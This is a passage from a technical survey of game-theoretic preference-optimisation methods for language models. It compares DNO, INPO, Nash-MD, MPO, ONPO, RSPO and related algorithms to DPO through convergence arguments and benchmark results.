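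Their experiments used β = 0.1 or 0.05. With β = 0.1 and c = 9.2, the implied step size is 92, and an exact update that large could nearly reach the best reply in one step. Training stops well before that point, as in SPPO. At the first update of a round, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, whatever its margin.

The training data also departs from self-play. In each round, the current policy generates five responses per prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo, the "teacher", generates a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scores all six responses on a rubric with a maximum of 6. A winner must score at least 5, and the loser must usually score at least two points less. Each round also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before it.

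Three rounds of training on UltraFeedback raised the seven-billion-parameter model Orca-2.5's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 22.6%. DPO on the dataset's stored pairs reached 19.5%. Rosset and colleagues also trained the starting model in one pass on the pooled pairs from all three rounds, and it reached 18.6%. This suggests that training in rounds helped in some way besides supplying better pairs, although the pooled run scored higher on MT-Bench (7.70 against 7.48).

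A run with ten times as many prompts and six rounds reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.1%. The paper's summary describes this as a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate. The length-controlled gain is 22.3 points. Average response length more than doubled, from 1,174 to 2,683 characters.

### An independent re-implementation

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of DNO and applied it to two other models. The runs date from 2024. GPT-4o scored the responses and supplied the teacher's answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts. These rates are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

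| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 7.1% |

Both models improved in every round and finished well above offline DPO, so the gains were not peculiar to Orca-2.5. But GPT-4o both scored the responses and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect answers that resemble its own. Responses also grew longer, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the responses instead, the smaller Llama reached 40.1% and kept 62% of the original gain, though GPT-4o still judged the result.

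Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method, using a separate set of Llama runs.

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No replay of earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

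Each change lowered the length-controlled win rate by about 6 to 9 points. The run without replay started from a different checkpoint, and its win rate was 9.9 points lower than that of a matching run. The differences in raw win rate were smaller. Removing the teacher's answers lowered it by less than one point, well within the standard error of up to 1.9 points. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on the length adjustment, which nobody has validated for answers as long as those from the full method. Every result also comes from a single training run, so variation between runs could account for some of the differences.

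The margin, which justifies setting z to 1, had little effect. Raising the minimum gap in rubric scores from one point to five cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The sweep does not test the rescaling argument, because a gap in rubric scores is only a rough proxy for a gap in win rates and β was 0.1 throughout. Rosset and colleagues had found a small benefit from filtering, with one epoch of offline DPO giving a raw win rate of 11.6% on large-margin pairs and 9.6% on all pairs.

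The number of responses per prompt mattered just as little. With one, three, five and seven responses from the current policy, the length-controlled win rates were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. With only one, every training pair compares the policy's response with the teacher's, and none compares two of the policy's own. The win rate that DNO's theory relies on, w_t, cannot be estimated from such data, yet the model scored as well as with five or seven responses.

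## Keeping a fixed reference policy so that the last policy converges

SPPO, REBEL and DNO all measure log-ratios against π_t and reset that reference every round. The convergence theorem for mirror descent covers the average of all the policies, but developers deploy the last one. Keeping a fixed reference policy, as DPO does, can make the last policy converge as well, though to the equilibrium of a different game.

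### Why the last policy moves away

Suppose the Nash equilibrium π* gives every response some probability. No response can beat π* more than half the time, and the average over π* is exactly 1/2, so every response must win exactly half the time against it. Therefore π* also wins exactly half the time against π_t. Averaging the logarithmic form of the update over responses from π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2

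The right side equals KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), the same quantity that measured the error in SPPO's constant. It is never negative, so every exact step takes the policy further from the equilibrium by this amount. In the running example, the distance grows by 0.003 at η = 1 and by 0.25 at η = 10. For small η, the growth is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it.

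If the equilibrium gives some responses zero probability, π* can beat π_t more than half the time and the distance between them can shrink. For example, when one response beats all the others, the plain update converges to it if the steps are small, but circular preferences can prevent convergence.

The table shows eight updates of the running example with η = 5. The last column is the highest win rate that any single response achieves against the policy.

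| Policy | A | B | C | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 57.0% |
| Plain update, last policy | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.79 | 59.5% |
| Plain update, average of all nine policies | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 53.9% |
| Anchored update (β = 0.1), last policy | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 53.3% |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 50.0% |

The plain update's last policy is easier to exploit than its starting policy, but its average policy is harder to exploit. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, report similarly poor last policies for standard deep reinforcement learning methods in Kuhn poker, a very small card game.

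### The anchored update

The remedy is to add a KL penalty to the game itself. With π_ref fixed throughout training, a player who chooses π against π' receives

J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

This is the regularised game that online IPO solves. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium, written here as π*_β. For a mirror descent step, take the derivative of J with respect to π(y) when both players use π_t:

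w_t(y) − β log [π_t(y) / π_ref(y)] − β

The last term is the same for every response, so it has no effect. Putting the rest in place of the win rate in the exponential update gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp(η w_t(y))

The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with weight ηβ on the reference. This reduces to the plain update when ηβ = 0. When ηβ = 1, the current policy enters only as the opponent, and the new policy is the best reply to it in the penalised game.

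With the anchor, each step multiplies the existing log-ratio against π_ref by 1 − ηβ before adding the new win rates, so the influence of past opponents decays geometrically. The plain update sums the win rates against all past opponents without this decay. The anchor's pull is proportional to ηβ and the outward drift to η², so the pull exceeds the drift when η is small enough.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turn this into a bound:

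KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β ‖ π_t) + 8C²η²

Here C is the larger of 1 and βB, where B bounds the size of any log-ratio against π_ref. With a constant η, the bound levels off at 8C²η/β. If η shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 32C²/(β²(T + 1)). This is last-iterate convergence, so nobody has to store old models. But the numbers are as unhelpful as those for the average policy. With β = 0.1 and C = 1, the second bound is 800 nats after three rounds and takes about 32,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

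The penalty towards π_t is still useful. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a similar algorithm and treats that penalty as necessary for exponentially fast convergence in general.

### A different equilibrium

With the starting policy as π_ref, the anchored policy in the table is within 0.01 of the penalised equilibrium for β = 0.1. That equilibrium gives A more than half the probability, while the unpenalised one gives half to C. The definition of equilibrium limits what this difference can cost:

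P(π' ≻ π*_β) ≤ 1/2 + β [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π*_β ‖ π_ref)]

At β = 0.1, an opponent two nats from the reference may win up to 70% of the time, but one close to the reference cannot win much more than 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Wang and colleagues count it as one because the penalised equilibrium does not reflect people's preferences alone. Munos and colleagues add the penalty deliberately, because a preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data. The second argument seems stronger for language models. They are trained against a learned preference model, and the exact equilibrium under that model would include any strange responses it wrongly ranks above better ones.

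### Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, came before the other anchored methods for language models and differs from the update above in its opponent. Let m_t be the geometric mixture of π_t and π_ref. Nash-MD computes win rates against m_t instead of π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

With this change, the error term is 2η² instead of 8C²η², and the same shrinking step size keeps the distance to at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The bound doesn't depend on a limit on log-ratios or on how rare any response is. Munos and colleagues contrast this with MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations that plays against the current policy. Its proven convergence rate depends on the smallest probability under the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model.

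Sampling from m_t is difficult because its normalising factor is another sum over all responses. Implementations instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, which is feasible but only approximates the opponent in the theorem, because it produces a different distribution over whole responses.

The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, is a policy gradient method. The policy generates y, the approximate mixture generates y', and the gradient of log π_θ(y) gets the weight

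P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

The developer now chooses a constant weight on π_ref in the mixture, which changes the policy that training converges to. Setting the average gradient to zero gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ m)/β), where m is the mixture of π and π_ref. This policy is a best reply to m rather than to itself, so it matches the equilibrium only if the weight shrinks to zero, as it does in the theorem.

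Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different weight, and used PaLM 2 to compare the summaries. The table gives each model's win rate against the model trained by pure self-play, which has a weight of 0. A weight of 1 means training only against the starting model.

| Weight on π_ref | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
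| Win rate against self-play | 59.2% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 49.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% | 21.1% |

Training mostly against the starting model clearly hurts. It is less certain that giving that model a small weight helps, because the win rate drops from 59% to 50% and rises again to 55% as the weight increases, which looks like noise between runs. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and say that the experiment was not meant to show which is best. Calandriello and colleagues did, and found that online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG.

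IPO-MD, also from Calandriello and colleagues, keeps the online IPO loss but draws both responses from the mixture. If the loss is fitted exactly, IPO-MD settles at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG with the same mixture weight. In their news summarisation experiment, IPO-MD did about as well as online IPO, so the mixture made little difference.

### INPO: the mixture inside the loss

Zhang and colleagues' method, iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), avoids sampling from the mixture. It generates both responses from π_t and minimises

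( log [π_θ(y_w) / m_t(y_w)] − log [π_θ(y_l) / m_t(y_l)] − η/2 )²

This is the IPO loss with m_t as the reference. The mixture m_t appears only inside log-ratios, and its normalising factor cancels between the two responses, so training requires only log-probabilities from π_t and π_ref. The fixed margin works for the same reason as in IPO, so when both responses are independent samples from π_t, the exact minimiser is the anchored update. Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size.

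In the experiments, the policy generates eight responses per prompt, and a knockout tournament finds the best and the worst in eleven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The selected responses are not independent samples, and training on only those two fits gaps larger than the true differences in win rate, as in the SPPO and IPO runs.

The main runs started from a supervised Llama-3-8B model and lasted three rounds. Every method in the table used the same preference model as its judge during training.

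| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterated DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO without the anchor | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

The fourth row sets β to zero, which turns m_t into π_t and removes the last-iterate guarantee. This lowers the AlpacaEval score by one point, less than the standard error of about 1.7 points. The anchor also helped on all three benchmarks when a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the labels, so a small benefit is plausible. But INPO without the anchor still beats iterated DPO by 13 points, so most of INPO's lead must come from something else, perhaps the squared loss with its finite margin, or tuning. The lead without the anchor is hard to reconcile with the SPPO experiments, in which iterated IPO, a method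 nearly identical to INPO without the anchor, scored below iterated DPO.

INPO also did better with labels from the preference model than with labels from the reward model. With the reward model's labels, it scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval. Iterated DPO scored almost the same on AlpacaEval with either set of labels (28.5% and 28.3%), but it scored 5.4 points higher on Arena-Hard with the preference model's labels.

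### Moving the anchor to reach the original equilibrium

Wang and colleagues' method, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), aims for the equilibrium without a penalty. It solves the penalised game, makes that game's equilibrium the new anchor, and repeats. If π_n is the current anchor, the next one satisfies

π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_{n+1}) / β)

This looks like a plain mirror descent step with η = 1/β, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. The change reverses the drift. When π* gives every response some probability, the same calculation as before now gives

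KL(π* ‖ π_{n+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_n) = −KL(π_{n+1} ‖ π_n)

so every move of the anchor brings it closer to the equilibrium. Optimisation researchers call this the proximal point method. It is expensive because π_{n+1} appears on both sides of its own definition, so each move requires solving a game.

For that inner game, Wang and colleagues use magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is the anchored update with a slightly smaller step size, η/(1 + ηβ). If η is small enough relative to β, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + ηβ at every step. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of anchors then converges to the original equilibrium, but they don't give its rate.

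Their implementation loses this property. To save memory, it freezes the opponent as well as the anchor, and replaces both with the current policy after a set number of steps. Between replacements, training maximises P(π ≻ π_n) − β KL(π ‖ π_n). The solution is proportional to π_n(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_n)/β), which is the plain mirror descent step with win rates against the old policy. Stopping the inner loop early only makes the step smaller. So if each inner problem were solved exactly, the implemented method would circle the equilibrium as the plain update does.

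The main experiment trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts for three rounds and scored its answers with a separate cost model, where lower is safer. On one test set, the cost fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and then −11.38. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.18. With GPT-4o as the judge, the final model's answers beat the starting model's in 79.5% of comparisons and lost in 9.6%, with ties in the rest. An ablation that kept the anchor fixed also did worse, but this does not show that MPO came closer to an equilibrium, because a fixed anchor holds the policy nearer its starting point and here moving further meant safer answers. Gains in general ability were small. Four rounds on Llama-3-8B raised its average on six harder benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95.

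### Nash Prox: two anchors

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) use the proximal point method only to stabilise training. They keep π_ref and its penalty permanently, aim for the penalised equilibrium, and add a second anchor that moves during training.

The paper begins with online IPO, whose gradients match those of self-play up to scaling and clipping, even on individual samples, so one analysis covers both. It proves that the last policy converges when β is above a threshold that depends on how the network's parameters affect its outputs. The threshold arises because every update also changes the opponent, which changes the best reply used to define the policy's remaining error. It is not known whether convergence requires this threshold or whether a better proof could remove it. In the paper's small simulated games, the error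 sometimes rose during training for all the baselines, including online IPO.

The second anchor removes the threshold by strengthening the penalty in each inner game. The practical method, Nash Prox, uses a "target" policy whose parameters are a moving average of the trained model's. Its loss has the same form as INPO's, but the step size is 1/(β + β_target), where β_target is the weight on the second anchor, and the target policy replaces π_t in the mixture. Nash Prox also samples responses from the policy being trained, so the opponent is the new policy, as the proximal point method requires, rather than the policy from the start of the round.

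In theory, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + β/(2β_target) each time the anchor moves. The simulated games used β_target = 10β, so that factor is 1.05 and the distance halves in about 14 moves. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε² for a single prompt and 1/ε⁴ across many prompts. These results assume well-behaved parameterisations, such as a separate adjustable score for each response, and nobody has verified the conditions for a transformer.

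In the language model test, Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with labels from a two-billion-parameter judge, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the outputs. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4%. The 99.9% confidence intervals are ±1.7 points, but they do not cover variation between training runs. Online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, the reverse of Calandriello and colleagues' result on summarisation. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD because sampling from the mixture would have raised the compute for each configuration to around 1,000 GPU-hours.

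### ONPO: forecasting the next win rates

Optimistic mirror descent fights the circling without an anchor. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply it to the game with no KL penalty and call the method optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO). Before each round, it forecasts that the next win rates will equal the latest ones. After the first round, the log-ratio between successive policies becomes, up to a constant,

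η [2w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y)]

A response whose win rate is falling therefore gains less than it would under the plain update. ONPO trains two models per round on the same pairs. The first applies the observed win rates to an auxiliary policy, and the second applies the forecast to the result. Both use the squared pairwise loss with a margin of η/2.

Zhang and colleagues state that the duality gap of the average policy is at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one and the step size η is the smaller of 1/2 and √D. The 1/T rate improves on the usual 1/√T, but the √D cannot be right when D is large. Suppose there are two responses, the better one always wins, and it starts with probability e^(−100), so D is 100. With η = 1/2, the odds of the better response grow by a factor of e^(1/4) per round. After 200 rounds its probability is still about e^(−50) and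 the gap is still almost 1, while the stated bound is 0.2. The standard analysis gives a bound proportional to D/T at this step size. This keeps the 1/T rate but has a much larger constant.

The theorem also does not cover the last policy. Zhang and colleagues output that policy, though they acknowledge that it may not converge without the KL terms. Munos and colleagues point to a closely related algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, whose last policy does converge. Near the equilibrium of the running example, a linear approximation of the optimistic update spirals inwards when the step size η is below about 5.8 and outwards above it. ONPO's experiments used η between 67 and 200. As with SPPO, training stops far short of the targets these values imply, so neither the guarantee nor the instability describes what happened in the runs.

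| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | 28.3% | 31.9% | 32.0% | 22.2% |
| SPPO | 38.5% | 32.9% | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| INPO | 44.2% | 37.0% | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| ONPO | 48.6% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 29.7% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. ONPO's clearest lead over INPO is on Mistral, at 7.5 points. On Llama it leads by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and trails slightly on Arena-Hard. Baseline scores vary too much between experiments for a 4.4-point lead to be conclusive. SPPO scored 32.8% in the INPO experiments and 38.5% in the ONPO experiments, although largely the same team ran both and both started from a supervised Llama-3-8B model.

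### RSPO: choosing a different penalty

The anchored update depends on the penalty being KL(π ‖ π_ref), because that penalty produces the geometric mixture. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) allow other penalties more simply, by adding λR(π_θ, π_ref) to the SPPO loss, where R is any measure of distance from the reference. They extend magnetic mirror descent to show that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R, provided that R is sufficiently convex and η is no larger than the weight on the penalty.

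The settings used in practice are far from meeting that second condition. RSPO is designed to leave SPPO's other settings unchanged, and SPPO's default η is 1000. The best Mistral run used penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.5.

Tang and colleagues first ran SPPO for longer, training Mistral-7B for nine rounds. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval peaked at 29.17% in the third round. They attribute the later decline to over-optimising for PairRM, the small judge. The next table gives the same measure for different penalties. "Forward KL" reverses the arguments to KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it heavily penalises the policy for dropping responses that the reference often produces. Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's answers to one prompt are, so a lower score means more varied answers.

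| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 0.758 |
| χ² | 26.70% | 28.78% | 29.97% | 0.739 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 25.52% | 32.26% | 34.21% | 0.691 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) and forward KL | 23.16% | 27.91% | 35.44% | 0.714 |

A gain of almost seven points is much larger than the one point INPO gained from its anchor. Part of the difference may come from the judge, PairRM, which is far smaller than the eight-billion-parameter preference model in the INPO runs. A weaker judge makes more errors, so a reference that limits their effect helps more. Tuning also favours RSPO, because Tang and colleagues chose the type and weight of the penalty for each model to raise the length-controlled win rate. On Llama-3-8B, the best penalty raised it from 38.77% to 43.66%.

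Strengthening the ordinary KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), made Mistral's answers longer, although the reference model's answers were shorter than the trained model's. The penalty therefore does not simply hold the policy close to its starting behaviour. Forward KL did shorten the answers, which is why the best combination for Mistral includes both penalties.

### Several opponents

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single opponent with a group. Its method, MNPO, starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' policies and multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times its average win rate against them. If every opponent is a copy of the current policy, this is the plain update. The practical version uses a weighted set of past policies, and the geometric mean then acts as an anchor. For instance, if the opponents are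 π_t and π_ref with equal weights, the geometric mean is the same mixture as in the anchored update with ηβ = 1/2.

MNPO's loss is a squared pairwise loss like INPO's, with log-ratios averaged over the opponents. The stated guarantee, a gap of order 1/√T, again covers only the average policy and assumes that all players share one annotator. Another variant uses several annotators with different preferences and has no guarantee. MNPO outperformed earlier game-based methods on instruction-following benchmarks, but because past policies also serve as anchors, these comparisons do not isolate the benefit of having more opponents.

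### Responses that the policy never samples

All these guarantees assume exact win rates for every response, including responses that the policy almost never produces. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study what happens when the win rates come from samples. They construct a game in which INPO fails with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as

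4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. Failing here means that the duality gap stays above a constant in every round. At β = 0.1 the exponential is only about 12, so the result is harmless. At β = 0.01 it is 7 × 10^10, and INPO can fail at least half the time until it has collected about nine billion samples.

This happens because the penalised equilibrium multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). Win rates can differ by up to 1, so the equilibrium can raise one response's odds against another by a factor of up to e^(1/β). A response with most of the probability at equilibrium may therefore be so rare under π_ref that the policy never generates it, which leaves no comparisons from which to learn how good it is. Lowering β brings the penalised equilibrium closer to the original one but makes this problem exponentially worse.

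Nan and colleagues' remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), trains a second policy as an explorer. The explorer searches for opponents that expose poorly covered parts of the game. Each comparison pairs one of its responses with one from an earlier version of the main policy. The loss also rewards the main policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which stops exploration from destabilising it. With these two changes, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially in 1/β. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the exact mirror descent updates, except very close to the equilibrium.

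For language models, they replace the explorer with an approximation that needs less compute. On several benchmarks, this version improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than the other preference methods they tested with the same amount of compute.

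## Where the mirror descent updates and DPO agree and where they part

Unlike the mirror descent methods, DPO assumes that a reward function explains the preferences. But the two approaches update the model in almost the same way when it generates both responses in each pair. They differ mainly in which pairs they train on, which reference policy the loss uses, and how long they train on each batch.

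### The first gradient of a round

At the start of a round, the policy in training equals the reference, π_t. The responses y and y' are independent samples from π_t, and the annotator prefers y with probability P(y ≻ y'). As before, d is the difference between two log-ratios, and g(y) is the gradient of log π_θ(y).

All log-ratios are zero at this point, so any loss that depends only on d moves the parameters along g(y_w) − g(y_l). Averaging over the annotator's choice gives

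[2P(y ≻ y') − 1] [g(y) − g(y')]

Now average over the two responses. Swapping y and y' leaves this expression unchanged, so the terms in g(y) and g(y') contribute equally, and P(y ≻ y') averaged over y' is the win rate w_t(y). Therefore

E[g(y_w) − g(y_l)] = 4 E[(w_t(y) − 1/2) g(y)] = 4G, with G = E[w_t(y) g(y)]

The 1/2 drops out because g averages to zero under π_t. G is the policy gradient of the win rate, which is the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself.

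The DPO loss −log σ(βd) has slope −β/2 at d = 0, so its expected step is along 2βG. The squared loss (d − η/2)² has slope −η there, which gives 4ηG. SPPO with exact win rates gives 2ηG. All three steps point in the same direction, and adjusting the learning rate removes the difference in length.

For the squared loss, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) shows that sampled comparisons give the same expected gradient as exact win-rate differences, though individual updates are still noisy. Tiapkin and colleagues interpret online IPO as a policy gradient method in which each response in a pair serves as the other's baseline, and Calandriello and colleagues suggest that contrasting the two responses may reduce the noise. DPO's first update has the same form, so it should benefit equally.

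G differs from a mirror descent step. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, G would change each score by π_t(y)(w_t(y) − 1/2), whereas mirror descent would change it in proportion to w_t(y) − 1/2. In the running example, with current policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), G changes the scores of A, B and C by 0.035, −0.033 and −0.002. Mirror descent changes them in proportion to 0.07, −0.11 and −0.01, so B should move furthest. The methods reach the mirror descent update only by training to the minimum of the loss.

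### What DPO fits at its minimum

Write s(y) for β times the log-ratio of y. This is the score that DPO's Bradley-Terry model gives to y. With unlimited independent pairs from π_t, the DPO loss is

−Σ_{y,y'} π_t(y) π_t(y') P(y ≻ y') log σ(s(y) − s(y'))

Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives

Σ_{y'} π_t(y') σ(s(y) − s(y')) = w_t(y)

The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y against π_t, and the right side is the true win rate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive this condition for any preferences, including circular ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how training moves towards it. A gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the current model predicts.

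The fitted model can match every win rate and still be wrong about most pairs. In the running example it predicts the following.

| Pair | True probability that the first wins | DPO's fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The fitted model ranks the wrong response higher in two of the three pairs, but its average for each response is exactly right, at 0.57 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.49 for C.

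The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so the scores rank the responses exactly as their win rates do. One fully fitted round of DPO therefore puts the changes in the same order as a mirror descent step. Their sizes are also close. When the scores are close together, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, and the condition becomes

s(y) − s̄ ≈ 4 (w_t(y) − 1/2)

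where s̄ is the average score under π_t. Dividing by β turns scores into log-ratios, so the round resembles a mirror descent step with η = 4/β.

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.636 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| Mirror descent, η = 4 | 0.632 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.0003 | 0.015 |
| Mirror descent, η = 40 | 0.984 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

At the common setting β = 0.1, a fully fitted round nearly jumps to the best reply. Real runs stop well short of that.

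The approximation always errs in one direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between two scores is at least four times the gap between the win rates, because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4. The error grows as preferences become more lopsided. If two responses are equally likely and one beats the other 99% of the time, the score gap is log 99, or about 4.6, while four times the win-rate gap is only 1.96.

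Because both methods rank by average win rate, they make the same mistakes. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. If all three are equally likely, Y has a win rate of 0.60 and X only 0.57, so both methods raise Y more than X. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, some preferences lead IPO to rank another response above the one that beats all the others. DPO produces the same ranking from the same pairs, so the result applies to it too. New samples can correct the error in this example, because X overtakes Y once Z makes up less than a quarter of the responses.

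Under Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO's fitted scores equal the true rewards, up to a constant, whatever policy generated the pairs. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which sampling does not affect DPO's optimum. Even in this case, mirror descent depends on which responses are used as opponents, because they affect a response's win rate.

### Which pairs the loss sees

If the pairs come from a stored dataset with distribution μ, DPO's fitted scores reproduce win rates against μ instead of π_t. Suppose the data in the running example came from another model that produced C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. B's win rate against μ is then 0.63, the highest of the three, although its win rate against the current policy is the lowest, so DPO would raise B's probability while a mirror descent step would lower it.

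Choosing the best and worst of five responses also concentrates the update on responses near the top and bottom of the judge's ranking. Suppose that ranking is strict, and let u be the fraction of π_t's responses that rank below y. Then y is the best of its group with probability u⁴ and the worst with probability (1 − u)⁴, so the first gradient pushes it in proportion to u⁴ − (1 − u)⁴. With random pairs, the push is proportional to u − 1/2. Both methods push responses above the median up and those below it down. A response at the 75th percentile gets 50% of the push that the best response gets under random pairs, but only 31% under best-against-worst selection. At the 60th percentile, the figures are 20% under random pairs and 10% under best-against-worst selection.

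DPO's loss also has no minimum when the responses are strictly ranked. The top response wins every comparison, so no finite score can reproduce its win rate, and the loss keeps falling as that score rises. The same happens whenever one group of responses always beats the rest, and for any prompt with a single labelled pair. The squared losses still have finite targets in all these cases.

DPO's weight on a pair falls slowly as the gap grows. At β = 0.1, it drops from 0.5 to 0.25 at a gap of 11 nats and to 0.01 at 46 nats. The step size then depends on how long training runs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier findings that DPO does poorly on nearly deterministic preferences without further regularisation.

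### After the first gradient step

The directions start to differ as soon as the policy moves. Let ℓ(y) be the log-ratio of y, ℓ̄ its average under π_t, and q(y) the win rate that DPO's fitted model currently predicts for y. With random pairs from π_t, each loss moves the parameters along the average of g(y) times the following weight.

| Loss | Weight on g(y) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 2β [w_t(y) − q(y)] |
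| Squared difference, margin η/2 | 4 [η(w_t(y) − 1/2) − ℓ(y) + ℓ̄] |
| SPPO | 2 [η(w_t(y) − 1/2) − ℓ(y)] |

At the start of the round, q is 1/2 and the log-ratios are zero, so the updates share the direction G. Later in the round, DPO compares win rates with predicted win rates, while the squared losses compare win rates with log-ratios. SPPO lacks the term ℓ̄ because it replaces log Z_t with a constant.

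Lowering the DPO loss without minimising it does not guarantee a higher win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) drew random policies over three responses, with a Bradley-Terry annotator, and found pairs of policies in which the one with the lower DPO loss also had the lower win rate. In the extreme case, a policy that always gives the best response maximises the win rate, but its DPO loss is infinite because it implies an infinite score gap between that response and the others, even though the annotator sometimes prefers another response.

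Many passes over the same pairs make the drift worse. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) combines DPO with PPO's clipping. The method, P²O, multiplies each log-ratio by the response's probability relative to a recent snapshot of the policy, and clips that multiplier to a narrow interval. A separate KL penalty limits the total distance from the original reference. Liu, Jiang and colleagues interpret the snapshot as the current policy in a mirror descent step.

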